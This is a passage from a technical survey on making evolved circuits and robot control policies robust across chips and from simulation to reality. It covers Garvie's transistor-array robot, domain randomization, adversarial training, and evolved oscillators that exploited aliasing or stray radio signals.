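In *Evolved Transistor Array Robot Controllers* (2020), Garvie, Flascher and colleagues evolved a controller on a real chip but simulated the robot, whereas most experiments simulate either the whole system or none of it. The chip was an analog device from Heidelberg University with a grid of 16 × 16 transistors, whose dimensions and connections a genetic algorithm could set with 6,144 bits. During evolution, the program converted the robot's simulated sensor readings into voltages between 0 and 5 volts, applied them to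 the chip's input pins, and converted the output voltages into simulated wheel speeds. To test a finished controller, Garvie and colleagues kept the same chip and replaced the simulated robot with a real wheeled robot with a radius of 6.5 cm and a camera that sees in all directions.

The simulator followed the method of Jakobi and colleagues, using equations fitted to measurements and noise at the measured level. For vision, Garvie and colleagues photographed the arena from every point on a 5 cm grid, once with the robot facing north and once facing south. At each step, the simulator picked one of the two nearest pictures at random, rotated it to match the robot's heading, and added noise. They also cropped out everything above the arena's walls, because a controller might otherwise have steered by laboratory objects that someone could later move.

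Each candidate normally had six trials from different starting positions. The six scores did not count equally:

F = 2 / (N(N + 1)) × (1 × best score + 2 × second best + … + N × worst score)

With six trials, the worst trial counts six times as much as the best, so the score lies between the average and the minimum. In the earlier example of three designs on four chips, design A (perfect on three chips and 0.40 on the fourth) would score 0.76 under this rule and lose to design B, which scores 0.80 on every chip. All candidates in a generation faced the same six sets of random disturbances, so none ranked higher just because its trials were easier.

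Ten evolutionary runs all succeeded at three tasks of increasing difficulty. Garvie and colleagues then measured typical controllers on the real robot, with ten evaluations per task:

| Task | Further generations needed (average) | Fitness on the real robot, relative to simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid obstacles | 261 | 95.1% |
| Find a target in an empty arena | 1,228 | 96.3% |
| Find a target in a maze | 5,590 | 93.1% |

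Garvie and colleagues had to correct their simulator before the maze controllers would transfer to the real robot, though they call the transfer seamless. In early trials, the robot's video arrived 600 milliseconds late, so it turned past landmarks before the controller received the image. Its front infrared sensors gave extremely low readings. Slow motor commands did not turn the wheels, so a controller that explored slowly in simulation stood still in reality. The researchers added all three faults to the simulator and evolved the maze controllers with them. Simulation usually requires someone to find and record each such discrepancy, but this was unnecessary for the transistors because evolution already used real ones.

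For the same reason, the percentages in the table measure only the gap between the simulated robot and the real one, not how well a controller would work on another chip.

### Two halves of one chip

Garvie and colleagues had only one transistor array, so they tested transfer between its two halves. In ten runs, they evolved obstacle-avoidance circuits using only the top half, then loaded them into the bottom half and moved the sensors and motors to the matching pins. All ten circuits failed there. In the run they describe in detail, the robot drove neat laps of the arena when controlled by the top half and spun on the spot when controlled by the bottom half.

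In a repeat of the experiment, each trial took place in either the top or the bottom half, chosen at random. All ten runs produced controllers that worked in both halves. The run described in the paper took about 500 generations, compared with about 300 for the run in a single half, so the extra robustness took only about 200 more generations.

If the two procedures were equally good, a split of ten successes against ten failures in the predicted direction would occur about once in 185,000 tries. However, the first ten controllers were tested in a half they had never met, while the second ten were tested only in halves they had evolved in. The result therefore shows that circuits that work in both halves exist and that evolution finds them reliably. Testing those circuits in a third region, not used during the search, would have shown whether they generalize.

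Garvie and colleagues think the result strongly suggests that the method would also work between chips. That may be right, but the two halves of a chip come from the same wafer, and during a test they share a power supply and a circuit board and are at nearly the same temperature, so none of these details varied. Garvie and colleagues call the experiments preliminary and say that the proper test would be on chips and regions where the circuits had not run before.

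Whitley and colleagues evolved a pulse oscillator on a newer FPGA without selecting for robustness, so their results provide a baseline for unprotected circuits. The oscillator failed or changed frequency on all the other chips they tried. It was also sensitive to cold, and at 7 °C the evolved output did not appear for several minutes, until the chip had warmed to nearly its usual temperature. These results don't show whether selecting for robustness would have helped.

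They also mention that loading a candidate takes about 3.5 seconds, and that they could not save time by spreading the population over several nominally identical FPGAs. This is probably because a candidate's score would then depend partly on which chip it was loaded onto. Thompson's plan avoids this problem by running every candidate on every chip, but the extra chips then add robustness without saving time.

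A compromise would be to send each candidate to a randomly chosen chip. A lineage could then survive only if its members kept doing well on whatever chip they got. This is domain randomization with real hardware instead of a simulator. The scores would be noisier, and the failure with the multiplier shows that redrawing the tests every generation isn't always enough.

### Charge left over from earlier tests

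Garvie and colleagues evolved circuits on the same transistor array to tell the spoken words "charge" and "move" apart, and noticed that the fitness of the whole population sometimes collapsed. Some circuits scored better after repeated tests, most likely because they used charge that had built up in the chip's stray capacitance. As these circuits took over the population, each test left the chip charged for the next one. Scores fell when a new variant happened to discharge it. Other circuits got worse the longer they stayed on the chip.

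The relevant condition is what ran on the chip just before each test. An experimenter who lists temperatures and voltages could easily overlook it, and testing on ten chips would not have helped, since the same charge could have built up on each of them. Loading random configurations between tests solved the problem by varying the chip's recent history, which had been nearly constant. Every circuit found afterward kept its fitness over long tests.

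Garvie and colleagues point out that a circuit of this kind would be acceptable in the field as long as the charge lasted. Most exploits of unmodeled physics are similar. A circuit can make good use of a physical detail that will always be present in the field, but it is hard to know that the detail always will be.

The final word recognizers were robust in other ways. Garvie and colleagues trained them on fifty recordings of Michael Garvie's voice, and a typical circuit recognized about 95% of new words that Garvie spoke live. It also worked for two coauthors with different voices and accents. Evolution succeeded in all twelve repeated runs. But the new voices, like the real robot, changed only the conditions outside the chip.

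### Alternatives to testing on more chips

Engineers can get portable circuits with less effort by forbidding designs that aren't portable. Gordon and Bentley describe early work at Japan's Electrotechnical Laboratory with a programmable chip that wore out after roughly 10,000 reconfigurations, too few for evolution on the chip itself. Researchers there evolved the circuits in a logic simulator and banned all feedback connections. Without feedback, the final output doesn't depend on the exact delay of any gate, so the circuit computes the same function on every chip that meets its specifications. Testing a sample of chips can't give as strong an assurance. But the ban also rules out every circuit that needs feedback to store information, along with anything as unusual as the tone discriminator.

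Adrian Stoica and colleagues added the simulator to the set of test conditions. Transistor circuits that they evolved on a chip did not always work in software, the reverse of the usual problem. In their "mixtrinsic" evolution, some candidates in each generation run on the chip and others in the simulator, so a lineage has to do well in both. A circuit that depends on a quirk of the chip or an error in the simulator fails when tested in the other. The only loopholes left are details that the chip and simulator share and flaws in the score. Stoica and colleagues also suggested reversing the method to reward circuits that behave differently on the chip and in simulation, as a way to look for physics that the simulator leaves out.

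Makers can also adapt each chip separately instead of using one design for all of them. Gordon and Bentley cite work on mobile phone filters in which a genetic algorithm corrects for manufacturing errors in each analog circuit. This lets the maker use cheaper components and throw away fewer chips. Whitley and colleagues cite a similar method for adjusting clock timing after a chip has left the factory. Searching again for each chip is practical here because people have already designed the circuit and the search only tunes it. Each result has to work on only one chip, so relying on that chip's quirks does no harm unless they change with heat or age.

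### Simulated faults and noisy weights

Simulated chips cost nothing, but simulation has a poor record with analog circuits. John Koza and colleagues evolved many analog circuits in SPICE, the standard circuit simulator, but according to Gordon and Bentley could not build them, partly because the simulator allowed extremely high currents. Koza's group also ran every simulation at 27 °C, so evolution did not select against circuits that worked only at that temperature.

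In *Automated synthesis of resilient and tamper evident analog circuits*, Kim, Wong and Lipson (2010) evolved low-pass filters, which let slow signals through and block fast ones, and scored each filter by its worst performance over a set of simulated faults. Thompson and Layzell used the same objective, but with four chips instead of a list of faults. Kim, Wong and Lipson then built filters and tested them physically. A simulator can break any component it models, including ones that would rarely fail in a small sample of real circuits. But it can only produce the faults on the list, while real chips can also have defects that nobody thought to include.

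Neural networks on analog chips face the same choice on a much larger scale. Such a chip stores each weight of the network as the conductance of a tiny device. Voltages representing the inputs drive currents through the devices, and the currents add up on a shared wire, so the physics does the multiplying and adding. The devices never take exactly the intended values, and a chip receives

output = sum of (wᵢ + εᵢ) × xᵢ

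where w is the intended weight, ε its error and x the input. The errors differ from chip to chip, but the manufacturer wants to train the network once and load the same weights into all of them.

Noise-injected training prepares the network for this in software. At each step, the program adds fresh random errors to the weights, measures the network's loss (its error on the training data) with those errors in place, and adjusts the intended weights to reduce it. This minimizes the average loss over imaginary chips, so it is domain randomization applied to components. If the errors are small and independent, with mean zero and variance σ², the average loss is approximately

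L(w) + (σ²/2) × sum of the second derivatives of L with respect to each weight

The added term is large where the loss curves upward sharply, so training favors weights that can each be slightly wrong without much harm.

How well training with independent noise protects a real chip depends on whether the chip's errors are independent. In some memory devices, conductances drift downward together after programming, and these shared errors add up in the output, whereas independent errors would mostly cancel. Independent noise rarely produces such a drift during training, and increasing the noise is a crude substitute for modeling the drift, as it was for Meeden's light sensors.

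Training on one physical chip would expose the network to the drift and everything else about that chip, but the chip's programming errors would stay nearly the same from one step to the next. The network could come to rely on those errors, as Miller and Hartmann's multipliers relied on frozen gate errors. Measuring many chips and building the noise model from the results is a reasonable compromise, but the model still contains only the kinds of error someone chose to measure, with ranges taken from the chips available. To find out whether the model is good enough, the designers have to load one set of weights into chips that weren't used to build it and measure the accuracy on each.

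## Robot trials of domain randomization and worst-case training

Noise-injected training draws an imaginary chip at every step. Domain randomization does much the same with an imaginary robot and its surroundings, and engineers usually carry it out in five steps:

1. Choose the simulator parameters that might be wrong, and give each one a range.
2. At the start of an episode, draw a value for each parameter and set up the simulator with those values.
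3. Run the current policy in that simulator and record its rewards.
4. After a batch of episodes, adjust the policy to raise its average reward, and return to step 2.
5. When training ends, load the policy into the real robot without further changes.

To train the arm that pushes a puck, Peng and colleagues drew new random simulator settings about every four seconds of simulated time. Training took roughly 100 million time steps, or eight hours on 100 processor cores.

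The distribution of values within a range also matters. Peng and colleagues varied joint damping from 0.2 to 20 times its default. Uniform sampling would have put only 4% of the simulators below the default, so they sampled on a logarithmic scale, which put 35% there.

### The founding trials

Tobin and colleagues trained networks to locate objects using only simulated images with random textures, then tested them on 480 webcam photographs of eight simple shapes. The average error was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. A Fetch robot using two of the most accurate networks picked up the target in 38 of 40 cluttered scenes. With 10,000 training images, accuracy on the photographs fell sharply if the images used fewer than 1,000 different sets of textures.

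They also left out other kinds of variation and measured the average error on real photographs:

| Training images | Target alone | Other objects present | Target partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything varied | 1.3 cm | 1.8 cm | 2.4 cm |
| Camera in one place | 2.0 cm | 2.4 cm | 2.9 cm |
| No other objects | 1.5 cm | 7.2 cm | 7.4 cm |

The last row shows the effect of keeping one detail fixed during training. If every training image contains a single object, the network can treat whatever is on the table as the target. This is hard to detect in photographs of the target alone, where the error rises by only 0.2 cm.

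Randomized dynamics had their own real test on the puck-pushing arm, where a trial succeeded if the puck ended within 7 cm of its target:

| Training | Memory | Success in simulation | Success on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomization | None | 51% | 0 of 10 |
| Randomized | None | 83% | 8 of 12 |
| Randomized | Last eight states and actions | 87% | 14 of 20 |
| Randomized | Recurrent network | 91% | 25 of 28 |

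Comparing 25 of 28 with 0 of 10 overstates the effect of randomization, since the two policies also differ in memory. The fair comparison is between the two policies without memory, which succeeded in 8 of 12 trials with randomization and 0 of 10 without it. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 650 tries, so randomization clearly helped. The benefit of a recurrent network over no memory is less certain, because chance would produce the gap between 25 of 28 and 8 of 12 about one time in ten.

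Peng and colleagues also trained policies with one source of variation removed from each. Success on the robot fell to 14 of 22 trials with fixed link masses and 13 of 27 with fixed puck friction. It fell much further with a constant time between actions, to 5 of 17, and without sensor noise, to 3 of 12. Variation in timing and sensor noise mattered most, and an engineer who attributed the reality gap to weights and friction might well have left both out.

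OpenAI's robot hand had the harder task of turning a block to one target orientation after another. Andrychowicz and colleagues trained five policies and gave each one ten trials on the same hand. They interleaved the trials in case the hand changed during testing. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, ran out of time or reached 50 targets.

| Left out of training | Median targets reached | Mean | Lowest and highest |
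|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 | 18.8 | 1 and 50 |
| Sensor noise | 8.5 | 15.1 | 1 and 45 |
| Random physical parameters | 2 | 3.5 | 1 and 7 |
| Delays, backlash, random forces and similar effects | 2 | 3.5 | 0 and 16 |
| All of these | 0 | 1.1 | 0 and 6 |

Each row tests only one trained policy, so luck in training could account for part of the difference, but the drop from 13 to 0 is hard to explain that way. Full randomization needed about 100 years of simulated experience to reach the performance that training in the plain simulator reached in about 3. It also didn't fully close the gap between simulation and the robot, since the fully randomized policy reached a median of 50 targets in simulation but only 13 on the robot.

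With a sphere instead of a block, the hand completed only a few rotations in a row. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest this may be because they had not randomized any parameters related to rolling.

### Ranges that widen automatically

Choosing the ranges for the hand had taken months of adjustment. For the Rubik's cube, OpenAI's researchers replaced this work with automatic domain randomization (ADR), which *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* describes. Every parameter starts with a zero-width range at its calibrated value. In some episodes, the program sets one parameter to one end of its current range and draws the others as usual. After enough of these episodes, it averages the policy's successes. If the average is above an upper threshold, that end of the range moves outward by a fixed step, and if it is below a lower threshold, the end moves back in.

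The researchers first tried ADR on the block, again with ten real trials per policy:

| Policy | Mean targets in simulation | Mean targets on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy, as first measured | 43.4 | 18.8 |
| Same policy, run again in 2019 | 33.8 | 4.0 |
| New policy with the 2018 ranges | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| New policy with ADR, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| ADR, much longer training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

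The third and fourth rows give the cleanest comparison. The policy with hand-chosen ranges did slightly better in simulation but far worse on the real hand, so good average performance across many random simulators did not predict transfer to the robot. Wider ranges may not be the only reason ADR did better on the hand. ADR also starts with an easy problem and gradually makes it harder, which sped up learning in a separate simulated experiment.

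The same pattern was more extreme in the vision network that tracked the cube. Without randomization, its average error in orientation was 4° on simulated images and 129° on real ones. Two orientations picked at random differ by about 126° on average, so the network did no better than guessing on real images. With randomization, the error was 6.5° on simulated images and 7.8° on real ones.

On the cube itself, the best policy completed a full scramble, which is as hard as solving the cube, in 2 of 10 trials. It got at least halfway in 6. These trials used a cube with built-in sensors that reported the angles of its faces. With cameras alone, the policy got halfway in 2 trials and never finished. A policy trained with hand-chosen randomization ranges never got halfway. Most of the best policy's training took place over several months, during which the researchers also changed the simulator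 and the network, so its performance can't be attributed to ADR alone.

### Policies that work out which simulator they are in

A recurrent network carries a set of numbers, its hidden state, from one time step to the next, so it can use earlier events in an episode to estimate a block's weight or a motor's delay. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that after five seconds of simulated handling, they could tell from the hidden state whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80% of cases, although they had not trained the network to record block size.

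The cube policy behaved the same way. OpenAI's researchers ran 10,000 simulated trials and timed how long the hand took to flip the cube. The first flip took about 5.6 seconds, and the time gradually settled at around 4. When they erased the policy's hidden state after the tenth flip, the time jumped and then fell again. Redrawing the physical parameters mid-trial had a similar effect and also made failures more likely, probably because the policy was still acting on its estimate of the old parameters.

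The cube policy's hidden state predicted the cube's size with over 80% accuracy but its mass with only 50% to 60%, where 50% is guessing. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* suggests that mass matters less when a policy flips the cube slowly and deliberately. The hidden state of the block policy, which tosses its block around, held more information about mass.

Memory seems to help because the conditions vary. In a simulator without randomization, policies with and without memory learned the block task equally fast and well. With randomization, the policy with memory did better in simulation and reached a median of 13 targets on the real hand, against 3.5 without memory (though the researchers ran those trials at different times). Valassakis and colleagues found no such benefit on their arm, whose episodes were only 60 to 80 decisions long. Peng and colleagues' training episodes were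 not much longer, at 100 decisions, so episode length may not fully explain the difference.

Randomizing colors therefore encourages a network that locates objects to ignore color. But the best way to hold a block depends on its size, so randomizing sizes rewards a policy for finding out the size and relying on it.

### What memory does to exploits

The same reasoning applies to a fault that exists in only some of the simulators. With the scores from the earlier chip example, a sound strategy scores 0.80 in every simulator, while an exploit scores 1.00 in simulators with the fault and 0.40 in the rest. Let q be the fraction of simulators with the fault.

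A policy without memory has to commit itself and, as with the chips, the exploit wins on average only if q is above two thirds. A policy with memory can try the exploit, see whether it works, and fall back on the sound strategy if it doesn't. Suppose the test costs 0.05. The average is then

0.95q + 0.75(1 − q) = 0.75 + 0.20q

which is better than 0.80 as soon as q is above one quarter. If half of the simulators have the fault, randomization removes the exploit from the policy without memory but keeps it in the policy with memory.

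This may do little harm. If the real world lacks the fault and the test is safe, the robot loses 0.05 and carries on. But some tests aren't safe, since a hand that drops its cube can't pick it up again. The policy may also recognize the fault by another sign, such as low friction, because the two occurred together in the simulators. On a real slippery floor without the fault, it would then use an exploit that doesn't work.

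Maximizing the minimum score would rule out the test in this example, because the test's lowest score is 0.75 and the sound strategy's is 0.80. It would not rule out the test if the policy could recognize the fault without lowering its score.

### Training on the worst simulators

EPOpt, which optimizes the average over the worst fraction of conditions, changes only one step of the usual procedure. Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, drew 240 simulators per round, ran the policy once in each, threw away the best 90% of the runs, and adjusted the policy using the 24 that remained. Doing this from the start made learning unstable, so they used all the runs for the first 100 rounds. Their main test was a simulated one-legged hopper with random torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia:

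| Runs used for training | Mean return | 10th percentile | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator with average parameters | 1,710 | 414 | 352 |
| All runs | 3,224 | 1,354 | 1,198 |
| Worst 50% | 3,122 | 1,196 | 984 |
| Worst 10% | 3,063 | 2,848 | 1,618 |
| Worst 5% | 2,889 | 2,633 | 1,662 |

Plain randomization nearly doubled the mean compared with training in a single simulator. Compared with plain randomization, training on the worst 10% of runs lowered the mean by 5% but more than doubled the 10th percentile. Training on the worst half did worse than training on all runs by every measure shown, so the results don't follow a smooth trend, and some of the differences may be due to chance.

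In another test, Rajeswaran and colleagues kept the torso mass at 6 in every training simulator, varied only the other three parameters, and then changed the mass. The policy still worked over a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when mass had varied in training. Varying some details can thus give partial protection against changes in another that stayed fixed. That protection might not extend to a fault in collision handling, because torso mass affects a hopper's motion in much the same way as friction and inertia do, and such a fault might affect it differently.

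Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) keeps the simulator's parameters fixed and trains an opponent. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues alternated between training the robot's policy against a frozen adversary and training the adversary against the frozen policy. The adversary could push only at chosen points, such as the feet of a walking robot. It learned, for example, to push a cart's upright pole in the direction of travel when the cart was already moving quickly, so that the cart had to speed up even more to keep the pole from falling.

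The researchers trained 50 policies per task from different random starting points. On four simulated moving robots, policies trained against an adversary earned more reward on average than ordinary ones, even with no adversary present. They also mostly did better when the robot's mass or friction was changed, though neither had varied in training. All the tests were in simulation. The ordinary policies were trained without any disturbance, so the experiment can't show whether a learned adversary is better than random pushes, which take much less computation.

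### Problems with adversaries

Pinto and colleagues warn that a policy trained against a fixed adversary could overfit to the adversary's predictable behavior. A policy can come to depend on added noise in the same way. Training the adversary further is meant to prevent this, but the policy and the adversary can settle into strategies that neither can improve by small changes, even though a different attack would still beat the policy. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024), a set of standard tests for robust reinforcement learning, describes two remedies, which are to train against a population of adversaries and to add randomness to the search.

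A policy's score against the adversary it trained with is therefore weak evidence of robustness. A better test is to freeze the finished policy and train a new adversary against it, as Pinto and colleagues did. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) uses this test as its final evaluation. The new adversary may still miss the strongest attack.

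The opposite problem is an adversary that learns too fast. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) notes that it can then apply overly aggressive disturbances and make training unstable. The paper bases its remedy on the ratio of the cost an adversary causes to the size of its disturbance. In simulation, this improved resistance to pushes and to errors in mass, most clearly for a double pendulum on a cart.

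*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 robust methods under 273 kinds and strengths of disturbance. (This is a different team from the Chen and Hu who proved the theorem about policies with memory.) The robust methods did better than standard ones on average, but both groups got much worse as the disturbances grew. A method's intended target was also a poor guide to its strengths. For instance, a method designed for changed dynamics was not reliably the best when the dynamics changed. It is therefore safer to test methods on a new robot's likely disturbances than to choose one by its intended target.

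### Timid policies and better ranges

A well-known drawback of robust training is that it can make a policy too cautious. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that worst-case training can produce a policy that is too pessimistic and does badly in ordinary conditions. If the adversary has too much control, the policy may learn nothing useful. Wide random ranges can have a similar effect, because a cautious strategy may be the only one that works tolerably in all the simulators. Valassakis and colleagues' randomized policy for the sliding task may be an example, since it never dropped the object or got it to the target.

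The evidence doesn't show that worst-case training inevitably makes policies timid. The hopper lost 5% of its mean return when EPOpt trained on the worst 10% and about 10% when it trained on the worst 5%. Pinto and colleagues' policies improved on most tasks. Memory also helps, because a policy that has identified its simulator no longer needs one strategy for all of them, but being able to identify the simulator can also preserve exploits.

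Most of the proposed remedies choose the simulators more carefully.

Some methods fit the randomization ranges to real data. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop* (2018) introduced SimOpt, which works in rounds. According to *Robust Reinforcement Learning-based Autonomous Driving Agent for Simulation and Real World* (2020), each round changes the distribution of simulators so that the policy's behavior in simulation more closely matches its behavior in the real world. *DROPO* (2022) avoids repeated trials by fitting the distribution to existing recordings, which can include human demonstrations. It uses the kind of method that Fickinger and colleagues analyzed.

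Some methods widen the randomization ranges only while the policy still performs well. ADR does this one parameter at a time. *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (2023) introduced DORAEMON, which adjusts the whole distribution together, making the simulators as varied as possible while keeping the policy's chance of success above a set level.

*Learning Diverse Natural Behaviors for Enhancing the Agility of Quadrupedal Robots* (2025) uses a method called EASI, which evolves the simulator's parameter distributions instead of the robot's controller. A four-legged robot first collects data with a controller trained on rough parameter ranges. A neural network, the discriminator, then learns to distinguish real movements from simulated ones, and an evolutionary algorithm searches for parameter distributions that produce movements the discriminator classifies as real. Finally, the controller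 gets more training in the improved simulator.

| Method | What determines the simulators | Real data used |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen ranges | The engineer's judgment | Calibration, and often trial and error on the robot |
| ADR | The policy's success at each end of each range | Calibration of the starting point |
| DORAEMON | The policy's overall success rate | None |
| SimOpt | The mismatch between real and simulated behavior | New trials in every round |
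| DROPO | The probability of the recordings | One existing set |
| EASI | A discriminator's verdict | A limited set from a rough controller |

Active Domain Randomization falls between random draws and an adversary. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes how a second learner looks for parameter values that make the policy behave differently from how it does in a reference simulator, and training then uses more of those values.

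Each remedy can weaken the protection randomization is meant to give. Suppose a policy succeeds by exploiting a fault that disappears at high friction. When ADR tests the upper end of the friction range, the policy fails, so the program stops widening the range or narrows it. Training then includes few or none of the simulators that would expose the exploit. OpenAI's researchers don't report a case of this, and the policy may learn a sound strategy at the edge of the range before the range narrows. But a rule that widens ranges only where the policy succeeds treats a simulator that is too hard the same as one that reveals the policy's dependence on a fault.

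Fitted ranges have a different weakness, because a distribution fitted to a single robot narrows around it and leaves its particular motors and joints nearly fixed, much like the quirks of Thompson's single chip. In addition, EASI's discriminator receives only the robot's internal sensor readings, such as joint positions, so it can't detect an error that leaves those readings unchanged.

### Measuring the robot and correcting the simulator

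Fitting a distribution is close to system identification, in which engineers measure the robot and set the simulator to match. Getting the robot to do something informative is often the hard part. *ASID* (2024) trains an exploration policy in simulation. If the task is to hit a ball to a target, the robot first hits the ball in any direction and watches it roll. ASID then uses these observations to correct the simulator and trains a policy for the actual task. The method relies on exploration strategies transferring to the real world even when task strategies don't.

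A little data can be enough to adapt a model that has the right form. Rajeswaran and colleagues trained a hopper for a target whose mass and friction were far from the values the initial distribution made likely, and updated the distribution after every attempt. The hopper had a good policy after 11 attempts, and they estimate that learning directly on the target would have taken more than 20,000. However, the target was another simulator of the same kind, so the right parameters existed and the program only had to find them.

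A learned correction can, in principle, reproduce effects that the simulator's equations leave out. Peng and colleagues recount that in 2016 Paul Christiano and coauthors trained a model on real data to predict which action would make the robot move as the policy's action moved it in simulation. Such a correction can be trained without identifying the missing effect, but it is reliable only in situations like those in its training data. A policy that takes the robot outside those situations may be relying on the correction's errors.

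Identification and learned corrections reduce the gap between simulation and reality, and randomization prepares the policy for whatever gap remains. Researchers now tend to combine them. OpenAI's researchers carefully calibrated the hand, found that this improved performance significantly, and let ADR vary the parameters around the calibrated values. The 2025 work with EASI begins with rough randomization and then fits the distribution. For humanoids, Zhang and colleagues and Cha and colleagues add random torques because these are easier to tune or cover more kinds of error. Cha and colleagues' 2026 method uses random networks. The earlier Rubik's cube project also used them, in place of a trained adversary, to imitate effects missing from the simulator.

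### What a successful transfer leaves open

A real robot differs from its simulator in many ways that nobody has listed. If a policy works on the robot, everything it relied on was present during the trial and close enough to the simulation. Success on the robot is therefore better evidence than any score in simulation. The policy with manually chosen randomization ranges reached 42.5 targets in simulation but only 2.7 on the real robot hand.

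Most robot experiments include only a few trials. Ten successes out of ten are still compatible with a failure rate of about one in four. More trials on the same robot would narrow the range of plausible failure rates, but would not test anything that stays the same from one trial to the next.

OpenAI's block policy is a rare case of a policy that was tested again after its robot had changed. In 2018 it reached a mean of 18.8 targets. By 2019 the researchers had moved cables inside the fingers, extended the rubber on the fingertips and enlarged a pulley in the wrist, and the same policy reached a mean of only 4.0. They presume that changes to the setup caused the drop but do not say which ones. The 2018 trials could not have revealed a dependence on the old hand, because all of them used it. The later cube policy still made several moves when the researchers put a rubber glove on the hand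 or tied some of its fingers together, but they did not measure how much its performance fell.

A deliberate search for failures can expose more than extra trials do. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024) trained a four-legged robot's controller with random pushes of up to 100 newtons that changed five times a second. The robot withstood stronger pushes than it did with a controller trained without them, but it still fell when a learned adversary chose the attacks. Random pushes seldom form a dangerous sequence. If toppling the robot takes ten pushes in a row, each within the right eighth of all directions, a random sequence would topple it about once in a billion tries.

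They also attacked a previously published walking controller and trained it further on the successful attacks. The original controller quickly lost its balance on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress. The retrained one coped better, even though neither surface was one of the attacks. An adversary can expose only failures that its permitted actions can cause. Pushing a robot, for example, can't reveal that its controller depends on the exact routing of a cable.

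## Reported exploits that survive varied conditions

Random pushes and learned adversaries vary the forces on a robot but leave other parts of the test unchanged, such as the measuring instrument, the simulator's rules and the equipment in the room. Several reported exploits depended on one of those parts. Changing the chip, the layout or an object's mass did not stop some of these exploits and would not have stopped the others.

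### Oscillators at the wrong frequency

The Bell Labs circuits in *Evolving oscillators in silico* scored well through aliasing. They oscillated at a multiple of the target frequency, and the measurement gave the same result for both frequencies.

Aliasing happens when an instrument samples a signal only at regular intervals. As an invented example, suppose the target is 100 kHz and the instrument samples at 1 MHz, or once every microsecond. Between samples, a 100 kHz output completes one tenth of a cycle and a 900 kHz output completes nine tenths. Nine tenths forward ends at the same point in the cycle as one tenth backward, so an even square wave at either frequency gives five high samples followed by five low ones, and the instrument reads 100 kHz. In general, it reads the difference between the true frequency and the nearest multiple of the sampling rate.

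| Circuit | True frequency | Reading at 1 MHz | Reading at 800 kHz | Reading at 1.3 MHz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 100 kHz | 100 kHz | 100 kHz | 100 kHz |
| Honest, on a chip 3% slower | 97 kHz | 97 kHz | 97 kHz | 97 kHz |
| Aliased | 900 kHz | 100 kHz | 100 kHz | 400 kHz |
| Aliased, on a chip 3% slower | 873 kHz | 127 kHz | 73 kHz | 427 kHz |
| Aliased, much faster | 5,100 kHz | 100 kHz | 300 kHz | 100 kHz |

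A second chip at the same speed gives the same wrong reading. A chip that is 3% slower spoils the aliased circuit's score, but the experimenter sees 127 kHz and has no reason to suspect that the true frequency is 873 kHz. The experimenter would naturally conclude that the circuit is sensitive to the chip, as the Bell Labs circuits were. Testing on many chips might still favor circuits that actually oscillate at the target frequency, since a 3% slowdown shifts their reading by 3 kHz instead of 27 kHz. But an aliased circuit with a stable frequency would get a full score on every chip.

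Testing at a second sampling rate exposes the 900 kHz circuit, unless that rate is 800 kHz. But a 5.1 MHz circuit still passes at both 1 MHz and 1.3 MHz. Choosing the sampling rate at random for each test would be safer. Engineers usually solve this problem with a filter that blocks everything above half the sampling rate before the signal reaches the sampler.

This is a scoring flaw if the instrument counts as part of the score, or a fixed detail if it counts as part of the conditions. "Scoring flaw" seems the better label, because the fitness function rewarded the instrument's reading, which was wrong on every chip.

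### The evolved radio

*The Evolved Radio*, by Bird and Layzell, describes an experiment that already guarded against aliasing. Layzell wanted a 25 kHz oscillator made from ten transistors and no capacitors. The transistors plugged into a board of programmable switches, which a PC set in less than a millisecond to load each candidate circuit. A converter turned the output's frequency into a steady voltage before the PC sampled it, so a fast signal could not register as a slow one.

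Transistors, unlike loops of logic gates, almost never oscillate by chance, and early runs that rewarded only oscillation got nowhere. Layzell therefore also rewarded the size of the output, even if the output was just noise:

fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here *a* is the average amplitude, *f* is the average frequency and *k* is the converter's constant. f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of 20 readings taken over 2 milliseconds, and their ratio rewards a steady frequency. Below 60 Hz the circuit's score was only *a*, so it could not get the frequency reward from the 50 Hz hum of the British mains.

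Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored well but gave only a weak signal of 10 to 50 millivolts, whose frequency wandered when Layzell viewed it on an oscilloscope. They were amplifying radio signals from nearby PCs, which were steady enough over 2 milliseconds to earn the frequency reward. The tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial, connected to an open switch whose resistance was high enough for very faint signals to register. Many of the circuits that didn't oscillate reacted when someone's hand came near.

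So the designers had blocked the one outside signal they knew about, and the search found another. Which factor would have exposed it?

Testing each circuit with several sets of transistors would probably have made matters worse, because it could have eliminated the real oscillators and kept the radios. The real oscillators changed frequency by up to 30% when Layzell replaced their transistors with nominally identical ones. A radio gets its frequency from an outside signal, so new transistors might change the strength of its output but shouldn't change the frequency.

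A longer measurement would have caught circuits whose signal wandered, but it would still have missed a steadier radio source. Loading, settling and measuring took about 8 milliseconds per candidate, and a 200-millisecond window would have made each test about 26 times as long.

The relevant factor to vary is the board's surroundings. The PC that loaded the circuits had to stay on, but a metal shield around the board during some of the tests would have weakened the PC's signal, and the radios would have lost their score. This solves only half the problem, because the fitness function would still have rewarded amplified noise. Layzell could have dropped that reward once real oscillation appeared.

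Simulation would have closed the loophole completely, since a simulated circuit can't receive a signal that nobody put into the program. Bird and Layzell similarly argue that simulations can't evolve new kinds of sensor because the programmer has to specify in advance what a device can sense. But simulation would also have rejected the real oscillators, which did not oscillate when the researchers simulated them with all the stray capacitance they expected.

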